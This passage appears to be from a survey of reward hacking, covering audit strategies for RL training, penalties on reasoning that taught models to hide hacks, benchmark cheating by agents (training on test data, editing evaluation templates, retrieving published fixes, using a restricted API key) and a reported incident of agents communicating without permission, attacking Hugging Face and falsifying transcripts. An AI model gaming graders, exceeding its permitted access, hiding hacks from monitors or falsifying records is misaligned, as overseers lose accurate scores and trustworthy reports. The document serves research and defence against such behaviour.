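A monitor's accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented hacking. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, was right about 80% of the time, and penalties based on it eliminated hacking. With the simulated monitor with 90% accuracy, hacking averaged 15%. Accuracy reflects both missed hacks and false accusations, but only missed hacks affect $p$ in the calculation above. The researchers suggest that the probe may also have detected early signs of hacking.

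Monitors may get worse during training, as Uesato and colleagues' tampering detector did. In the LeetCode runs where hacking rose sharply, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points. In one of them, the answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. There were too few such runs to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitor.

### Choosing which answers to check

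A strong check catches hacks that a weak one misses, but running it on every answer can take too many resources. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) study how to use a limited number of strong checks. In their experiments, a weak check grades every answer. A strong check, such as the problem's real test suite, then audits some of the answers that passed and replaces the reward of any hack it finds.

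Their method starts with the groups in which the fewest answers passed. It audits every pass in one group, moves on to the next, and stops when it has checked a set share of all the passes. The reason is that a hack gains most when few other answers in its group pass. If $k$ of the $K$ answers pass, the rest fail, and training divides by the standard deviation, each pass has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}.$$

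In a group of 16 answers, each passing answer receives reinforcement of 1.68 when 4 pass and 0.56 when 12 pass. If all the passes are hacks, auditing them takes 4 checks in the first group and 12 in the second, and each check in the first group removes three times as much reinforcement as one in the second.

The penalty determines what the model learns when an audit catches a hack. In the earlier group of 4 hacks and 12 failures, if the caught hacks earn 0, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. If they earn −1, the average reward falls to −0.25, so each hack has an advantage of −0.75 and each failure has +0.25. These are the original advantages with their signs reversed, so Li and colleagues recommend a reward of $2b-a$ for caught hacks.

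Auditing a third of the passes can be enough, even though the earlier calculation required the monitor to catch half the hacks. That calculation assumed that every hack was equally likely to be caught, whereas Li and colleagues' method catches all the hacks in the groups where hacking gains the most and ignores the groups where it gains the least.

### What the audits achieved

Li and colleagues tested the method in the same LeetCode environment, starting from a version of Qwen3-4B that already hacked in 24% of its answers. Each run lasted 40 steps. The table gives the share of answers that were hacks in the last ten steps, with ranges over three runs.

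| Passes checked | Caught hack earns | Hacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.4% (one run) |
| A third, chosen individually at random | $2b-a$ | 45.6–55.8% |
| A third, whole groups in random order | $2b-a$ | 36.3–51.7% |
| A third, groups with fewest passes first | $2b-a$ | 0.0–0.2% |
| All | $b$ | 1.4–21.1% |
| All | $2b-a$ | 0.0% |

Random audits barely helped, even though they used the same penalty and could check the same share of passes. They also needed about twice as many checks, because hacks kept passing the weak check and so increased the number of passes to audit.

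The fifth row shows that even auditing every pass can leave some hacking if a caught hack only counts as a failure. With $p=1$ and $c=b$, hacking earns the same reward as failing, so an agent that would otherwise fail loses nothing by hacking. Correct answers that also replace the test function still earn full reward, which can sustain the behaviour.

The models replaced the test function much more often than one would expect from the hack rate. With whole groups audited in random order, 84% to 95% of answers in the last ten steps replaced it, though many also solved the problem. On a set of new problems, the trained models hacked 1.9% of the time on the easiest third and 31.8% on the hardest third, but they replaced the test function in well over 90% of answers to both. A developer who tested these models on easy problems would have seen few undeserved passes and might have concluded that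 they had hardly learned to hack.

The method stops working if the budget is too small. It suppressed hacking when it checked 20% of passes, but when it checked only 10%, the hacking rate stayed at 40% to 45%. A much heavier penalty helped only temporarily. The rate fell to 2% but rose to about 10% by the end of the run. When Li and colleagues continued training, it reached 45% within ten steps.

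Dividing by the standard deviation limits the effect of heavy penalties. In a group of 16, no advantage can fall below −3.75, however large the penalty. A heavy penalty on one answer also makes the others look good by comparison. In an example from Li and colleagues, the audit catches only one of four hacks in a group of eight answers. The caught hack gets a reward of −5.94 and an advantage of −2.42, but the other three hacks each still have an advantage of +0.59, more than the +0.17 for an honest failure.

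The second environment, Countdown-Code, uses arithmetic puzzles in which the model must reach a target from given numbers. The usual hack is to change the target. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on these puzzles and audited 28% of passes. In a one-run comparison, auditing the groups with the fewest passes first reduced hacking to 0.08%, while auditing groups in random order left it at 50.1%. The final accuracy on new puzzles was within about two points of the accuracy reached by auditing every pass, which took more than three times as many audits.

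A standard statistical correction also suppressed hacking, but the model solved 6 to 12 percentage points fewer new puzzles. The correction audits answers at random and enlarges each penalty so that the average reward matches that of a full audit. Choosing answers at random makes each update noisier, though Li and colleagues did not establish exactly how the noise reduces accuracy.

Developers may be able to predict whether an audit plan will work. Before a run, Li and colleagues estimated the total advantage that hacks would still receive under the plan. The sign of this estimate correctly predicted whether hacking would persist or nearly disappear in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had registered the prediction in advance.

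These results are convincing for two small environments, but they cover only 3- and 4-billion-parameter models and 40 training steps, so they don't show whether hacking returns in longer training. The models also wrote single answers, while an agent can take hundreds of actions for one reward. Li and colleagues treated the strong check as reliable. If it missed some hacks, training would reward them, much as it rewards hacks that the weak check misses.

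### Effects on other behaviour

Hacking learned in training can also change how a model behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic taught a model about reward hacks and then trained it in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to hack and also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent.

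Preventing the model from learning to hack, which a sufficiently strong penalty can do, also prevented this wider misbehaviour. When the model did learn to hack, ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks. Because the researchers gave the model its knowledge of hacks, the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would discover them on its own. But it does give developers a reason to prevent hacking during training, even if they plan to discard the inflated scores.

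The same researchers tested inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that hacking is acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to hack, but the other misbehaviour that had come with hacking largely disappeared. In the LeetCode environment, similar prompts did not reliably prevent hacking. When the prompt was removed, some runs showed little hacking and others a great deal. A developer who needs a model that solves the task therefore can't use inoculation as a substitute for penalising hacking.

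### A penalty on written reasoning

Penalizing what a model writes about a hack can teach it to hide the hack. Google found this in a small, non-production training run where a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
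|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Solution features associated with hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone who looked only at the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. If hacks rose by the same 26% as the associated features, silent hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed about constant. The penalty therefore probably caused the decline in mentions, though this compares only two runs.

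The loss matters because monitors catch far fewer hacks without this reasoning, as the tests in *Terminal Wrench* showed. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the accident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still penalize hacks that appear in the agent's actions or submitted work, and use the reasoning only to find hacks and repair the environments that allow them.

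### Safeguards in three training systems

Developers start by removing opportunities to hack, so there are fewer hacks to penalize. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes how IQuest Research did this for an open model trained to work from the command line. Before a run, the developers remove files that reveal solutions and delete later versions of the code from the project's git history. For some tasks, they build a fresh container with only the necessary materials. During the run, the harness restricts network access and blocks tool calls that would fetch an existing solution or hidden test. It tells the agent that the action is blocked, and the agent can continue without it.

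*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes similar precautions for Occamy-1.0, the Accio Team's open model for office and coding work. Some agents had found grading files in the workspace, and others had found the source dataset and its answers on public websites. The harness now adds grading files only after it has closed off the agent's process, and the team audits the agent's web searches for leaked answers.

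The evaluator can be the weak point, especially when a language model writes it. In *CUA-GYM*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 32,112 training tasks for agents that operate desktop and web applications. If one agent builds a finished example and also writes the program that scores it, the program tends to check for the steps used to build the example instead of the result. Wang and colleagues therefore had one agent construct the starting and finished states and another write the scoring program without access to the first agent's scripts.

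Wang and colleagues accept a task only if it meets five conditions. Both setup scripts must run, the finished state must score 1, the starting state must score 0, and the scoring program must contain no forbidden shortcuts, such as awarding points just because a file exists. These conditions test the scoring program on only two states, so it could meet them all and still give full marks to bad work. Several language models then vote on each task, which removed about 3,100 tasks. Finally, a strong agent attempts the remaining tasks, and a separate judge looks at the final screen. If the judge and the scoring program disagree too often, the program is revised. This stage removed another 1,278 tasks that were too easy or that the agent couldn't solve.

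Training on these tasks raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a separate benchmark of computer use, from 54.5% to 62.1%, so the model must have learned something more useful than how to exploit the scoring programs. But Wang and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on tasks made without the separation between agents, so the result doesn't show how much that separation helped. They also acknowledge that their programs score only the final state. An agent that destroys and recreates a document would score as high as one that edits it cleanly.

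Choosing which tasks to train on can also introduce reward hacking. Developers often drop tasks that a model never solves, because it learns nothing from identical failures. The Accio Team describes a task that required a broken tool. An agent couldn't pass honestly, but one sometimes passed by reading the database behind the tool. These occasional passes made the task look difficult but learnable, so a filter based on pass rates would keep it, and reinforcement learning would then reward the exploit. The team now uses the same isolation, access limits and audits for task selection as for training.

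Both companies audit the trajectories that remain. IQuest Research uses fixed rules and LLM judges, excludes confirmed hacks from its training data and turns the exploits it finds into new blocking rules. Excluding a hack works better when a model learns by imitating selected examples than in reinforcement learning, where the model may produce the same hack again. The company's design for reinforcement learning therefore adds penalties for hacking. It also distinguishes the model's mistakes from environment faults, excludes those faults from the learning signal and holds back samples affected by a broken evaluator.

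The Accio Team first runs automatic detectors, then has each trajectory reviewed in context. Every suspicious trajectory gets a second, independent review. The team checks the most serious cases against the raw tool calls and confirms a hack only if it can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. In its latest audit of 4,352 trajectories, it confirmed four hacks (0.09%), all from repeated runs of the same task.

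The team concludes that flawed tasks and evaluators, rather than strategic deception by the model, caused most of the hacking it observed. Four hacks on one task are consistent with that, but they are weak evidence about the model's general tendencies, especially since the safeguards had already removed many opportunities to hack. The 0.09% figure is best treated as a minimum, because the strict standard of proof could leave some real hacks unconfirmed and even the best monitor in HackBench missed many hacking commands. The audit was still useful because it traced all four hacks to a task that the team could repair or remove.

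## Audits and incidents in working systems

An audit of a working benchmark or product can reveal exploits that no experimenter planned, in a setting where the score has practical consequences. Ganhotra points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) that AI companies advertise new models with coding scores, and other companies use the same scores to decide which tools to buy. But audits seldom have a control group of the same agents on the same tasks without the flaw, and nobody knows how many cases audits miss.

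Audits that check only high-scoring runs can miss many cases of cheating. METR first looked for cheating by o3 on research tasks only in runs with unusually high scores (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). In the three task families where it found some, it then read every run and found far more, because many attempts at cheating had failed to raise the score. Its search methods also produced many false alarms.

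### Ten hours to train a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a task much like autoresearch, but on a larger scale. Each agent had 10 hours on one H100 graphics processor to make a small base model score as well as possible on a particular benchmark. A base model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, covering maths, science, coding, software tools, creative writing and health advice. The agents had unrestricted internet access, chose their own data and methods, and could run the evaluation script as often as they liked.

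In early trials with a simpler prompt, a Codex agent rewrote part of the evaluation software to inflate its score, and Claude downloaded a finished assistant model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues then wrote a clearer prompt, which prohibited training on the benchmark's test data, changing the evaluation script or its templates, and fine-tuning any model other than the one supplied. They also added an LLM judge that read the agent's code after the run. If the judge found cheating, the run received the untrained base model's score.

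In a later group of agents, the judge raised 23 flags for use of test data across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was overfitting. Opus 4.6 copied coding problems into its training data and renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot. Kimi K2.5 also broke the rule on models. After several failed attempts at training, it submitted a finished assistant model and explained why in its script.

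Other cases are less clear. GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on the test questions of BFCL, a benchmark for using software tools, whose public dataset labels those questions "train". Opus 4.6 used a public coding dataset that contains problems derived from a benchmark. An agent could do either by mistake. Opus 4.6 also studied which test questions its model had got wrong and wrote training examples aimed at those failures. The judge's instructions allow agents to look at the questions, which makes it hard to distinguish studying them from training on them.

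A rule in a prompt can also stop working partway through a long run. Some of the evaluations needed a key to OpenAI's paid service, and the instructions prohibited using the key for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted this restriction and switched to public data. At about hour seven, after several more failures, it used the key to generate training data. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the text the model could still see. The agent wouldn't have had to remember the rule if the key had been available only to the evaluator.

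### What a count of flags can hide

The flag counts give little support for Rank and colleagues' suggestion that cheating increases with capability. They base it on Opus 4.6, which was the best-performing agent and which they call the most prolific offender. Opus 4.6 had 12 flags in 84 runs, or 14%. Kimi K2.5 had only 28 runs and cheated on four benchmarks, so its rate was at least 14% too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the second-best agent, had no flags.

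The 14% average is also a poor description of how Opus 4.6 behaved, because eight of its 12 flags came from HumanEval, a set of short coding problems. It attempted HumanEval three times with each of four base models, and had no flags with one of them, SmolLM3. If each flag belongs to a different run, the judge flagged eight of the other nine HumanEval runs, but only four of the 72 runs on other benchmarks. A developer who saw only the average would expect occasional cheating on every benchmark.

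The judge's own errors add more uncertainty. Suppose it catches a share $r$ of the runs that broke a rule and wrongly flags a share $u$ of the others. If the true rate of violations is $\pi$, the share of runs with flags is

$$f = r\pi + u(1-\pi), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{f-u}{r-u}.$$

For Opus 4.6, $f$ is 14.3%. The true rate would be 18% if the judge caught 70% of violations and wrongly flagged 2% of honest runs, but 5% if it caught 95% and wrongly flagged 10%. These error rates are invented, but Rank and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may err in both directions, and they don't estimate how often. Comments that agents left in their code make many of the flags hard to dispute. However, the judge's instructions treat data as prohibited when nobody can tell whether they overlap with the benchmark, which probably leads to some false flags.

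### Reruns and replaced scores

The judge's instructions cover training data and models but not changes to the evaluation, which left room for another problem. According to the changelog on the PostTrainBench website, in March 2026 the team repeated the affected runs for five agents, including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, because the agents had edited the chat template, the fixed format that wraps each question given to the model. The changelog doesn't give the size of the correction.

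If the evaluator kept its own copy of the templates, such edits would be harmless. This would not have stopped Gemini 3 Pro, which in one run trained its model with the wrong format and then relabelled the model as a different type so that the evaluation script would choose another template. Gemini changed only its own submission and mentioned the trick in its final message. To close this gap, the evaluator has to choose the template according to the base model it assigned and ignore the model type given in the submission.

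Replacing a flagged score with the base model's score prevents an agent from raising its rank by cheating, but it makes the average harder to interpret. Opus 4.6 averaged 24.7% on HumanEval, while the smaller Sonnet 4.6 scored 42.4%. The replacement scores probably explain part of the difference. A run that fails to submit a model also receives the base score, so the same low score can mean that an agent cheated or produced nothing.

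The best overall score on *PostTrainBench* rose from 23.2% in the March paper to 27.9% in the conference version. The team added newer agents that spring, and Opus 4.7 took first place in April, so the rise may be unrelated to the audits.

### Agents that find the published fix

Coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench Pro use real bugs that programmers have since fixed, so the fixes are often public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* examines how often agents look them up. The study comes from Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer, which competes with the other models tested.

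Jain had an auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro without telling it which runs had passed. In 57% of the trajectories, Opus found the accepted fix on the public web and reproduced it nearly word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from later versions of the code still in the repository's history. In 63% of the runs that passed, Opus had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The maintainers of SWE-bench have since removed this later history from their environments, but Cursor was using older copies.

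Some leaks were less obvious. In one task, the agent followed good practice and tried to reproduce a bug in a program called jq, but the workspace contained a version in which the bug had been fixed. When the bug didn't appear, the agent inferred that someone had already solved it and went looking for the solution.

Cursor then built a stricter harness that removes the repository's history before the agent starts and restores it for scoring. It also blocks network access except to approved sites that supply software packages.

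| Agent | Benchmark | Standard harness | Strict harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% |
| Opus 4.8 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% |
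| Opus 4.6 (max) | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Comparing the harnesses gives this study something close to a control group. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point on both benchmarks, so the restrictions alone don't seem to make the tasks much harder, even though blocking the web could take away documentation that an honest programmer would use. A newer model might still make more legitimate use of the web than Opus 4.6 does.

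Leaks can distort comparisons between models more than they distort any one score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 beat Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points in the standard harness but by 6.0 in the strict one, so about 60% of the apparent progress disappeared. Composer 2.5 scored higher than Opus 4.6 in the standard harness and lower in the strict one. Jain concludes that reward hacking is far more common in newer models. That fits the three versions of Opus, but the gap between standard and strict scores was no larger for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4.

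Cursor has a commercial interest in these results. They make rival models' public scores look inflated, and Jain favours benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own. But Cursor's model, Composer, had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, and Cursor no longer considers Composer's standard score there reliable. Since Cursor published this, it was probably not trying only to discredit its competitors.

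### How much of the score depended on the lookup

It would be a mistake to conclude that 63% of Opus 4.8's successes were beyond its ability. If the audited runs are the ones behind the 87.1% score, the runs that retrieved the fix contributed

$$0.63 \times 87.1 \approx 54.9$$

points, and the rest contributed 32.2. Suppose Opus could still solve all the tasks in the second group under the strict harness. It scored 73.0% there, so another 40.8 points must have come from tasks on which it had previously retrieved the fix or failed. If nearly all came from tasks with a retrieved fix, Opus could solve about three-quarters of those tasks without the lookup.

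This estimate is rough, because a second attempt can succeed or fail by luck. Opus may also remember some fixes from training, and a package site may hold a later, repaired version of the same program. Still, running the tasks again without the leak measures what Opus can do much better than either obvious way of scoring the original runs, though it takes more time and money. Accepting every pass in the original runs gives 87%, which is too high, and rejecting every retrieved fix gives 32%, which is far too low.

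Anthropic used both kinds of correction in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the test report released with the model. One of the tests, BrowseComp, has 1,266 questions whose answers an agent has to find on the web. Anthropic improved its audit and found 11 questions that a multi-agent version of Claude had answered in an unintended way. It blocked the leaking sources and reran those questions. Claude still answered 8 of the 11 correctly, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

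Among single-agent setups, Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring one, where the improved audit found three cases that the original had missed. Anthropic marked those answers wrong without a rerun, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The corrections are much smaller than Cursor's, but they cover only the cases that the audit could find.

### Attempts that a sealed environment doesn't stop

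Sealing off the answer protects the score but doesn't necessarily change what the agent tries to do. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models on unseen problems in a hardened environment where the answer couldn't leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover it. The models searched the repository's history, then the underlying storage, and then the rest of the file system for a newer copy of the code or for hidden tests. They differed in how often and how far they searched, and the attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, as in Thaman's benchmark. As with edits to read-only tests, the scores don't record these failed attempts, so a developer would need the logs to find them.

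Gui argues that models learn this shortcut during reinforcement learning in environments that leak the answer. A training run at the AI company Poolside shows how that could happen. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin report that a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard, above much larger models. The score jumped because the repository history still contained the fixes. The team became suspicious when scores on other benchmarks didn't show the same jump. Those benchmarks worked as a second success criterion, but they raised suspicion only after the model had trained on the exploit.

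The Poolside case makes Gui's explanation plausible but doesn't establish it for other models. Programmers often search a project's history for related changes, and a model could pick up the habit from their example. Separating the explanations would require training one copy of a model in leaking environments and another in sealed ones, then comparing how often each searches when there is nothing to find.

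### When looking up a fix is legitimate

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a bug in its copy of some open-source software, and the maintainers fixed that bug last month. The agent should find and apply the existing fix, because the maintainers have probably tested it and using it keeps the company's copy close to the original. Writing a new fix would take longer and might produce a worse result.

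Finding a published fix spoils a benchmark score if the buyer wants to know how the agent will handle a new bug. A new bug has no published fix, so success at finding one predicts little about that job. Jain makes a similar distinction, noting that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses the context around a real codebase, and that broad access can be part of such a task. The people who run the evaluation have to decide what they want to measure, design the harness accordingly and report the setup.

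The type of material also matters. An agent fixing a new bug could usually find documentation, error reports and discussions of similar problems, but not hidden tests, and copying a grader's expected answers does not count as good work in any ordinary job. In Jain's study, one agent obtained hidden test files and wrote the exact error message they required into its solution, which would be special-casing even if the agent were allowed unrestricted web access.

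Evaluators cannot ban web access in every benchmark. BrowseComp requires agents to search the web, so the evaluator can only block pages that reveal the benchmark's answers, and new ones can appear at any time. PostTrainBench has the same problem because part of the task is finding good public training data, and some public data contain the test questions.

An agent can make its work easier to assess by saying where a fix came from. A reviewer can then accept the fix for maintenance but exclude it from a measurement of programming ability. A clear rule about web use in the prompt also helps, because without one, an agent that uses the web has not obviously disobeyed anyone. Other instructions can have side effects, though. Jain found that the model tried to retrieve answers more often when the prompt told it to keep working without stopping.

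### Audits of public leaderboards

A careful review of a benchmark's tasks doesn't reveal what agents will do while working on them. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes how the company had expert software engineers review 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, three per problem. They looked for tests that rejected correct fixes, ambiguous descriptions, and tests that could fail because of the computer's setup. The review produced SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems.

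Those flaws can all make a model look worse than it is, while leaks make it look better. An expert who reads the problem and its tests may have no reason to check whether the workspace or the web contains the fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Ganhotra treats this as the most visible case of wider problems with coding benchmarks, including contaminated training data, wrong reference answers, and scores that reflect pattern matching instead of ability.

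Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* announced that an agent acting as a judge would read every passing run in a submission. Most of the loopholes the maintainers had seen involved agents finding solutions on the internet. Submitters can challenge the judge's decisions, which gives them some protection against false accusations.

Reading only the passing runs is reasonable for a leaderboard, because a failed exploit doesn't raise the score, but it is a poor way to estimate how often agents try to cheat, as METR's experience with o3 showed. The maintainers also plan to publish the judge so that submitters can check their own runs first. This makes the process more transparent, but a submitter could keep adjusting an agent until the judge stopped flagging its runs. Occasional human review of runs the judge had passed would give some idea of how many hacks it misses.

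Ganhotra proposes a broader rule, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaks, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would be particularly useful to buyers because they could see which rankings change, as they can with Cursor's paired scores. They couldn't judge whether one model's lead is real from a note that the benchmark has leaks.

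### Figures from the companies themselves

In a system card, a company reports tests of its own model and decides what counts as reward hacking. The same behaviour can therefore produce very different figures. For Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a company could report that at least 57% of all runs retrieved the fix, that 63% of successful runs did, or that closing the leaks lowered the score by 14 points. If Anthropic published one of these measures and OpenAI another, a reader might see a large difference between their models where none existed.

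A fair comparison between the two companies would require running their models on the same tasks, with the same instructions and access, and checking the runs with the same detector. The companies would also have to agree on whether a failed attempt counts.

Gray Swan's tracker meets several of these conditions, because it runs every model through the same scenarios. Faisal reports that the seven models with the lowest rates of reward hacking all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tracker's results are better evidence for comparing companies than their separate reports, though a system card can cover internal uses and unreleased versions that an outside tester can't access.

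### When agents falsify the record

Nearly all these audits rely on a record of what the agent did, and an incident in July 2026 showed that agents may try to falsify it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark had communicated without permission, and that about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents mainly wanted to learn how to fool the automated scorer into giving them passing scores. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. The agents whose reasoning the investigators read wanted to deceive the scorer, not people, but a human auditor would have read the same altered record. Auditors should therefore check transcripts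 against a second record that the agents cannot alter.
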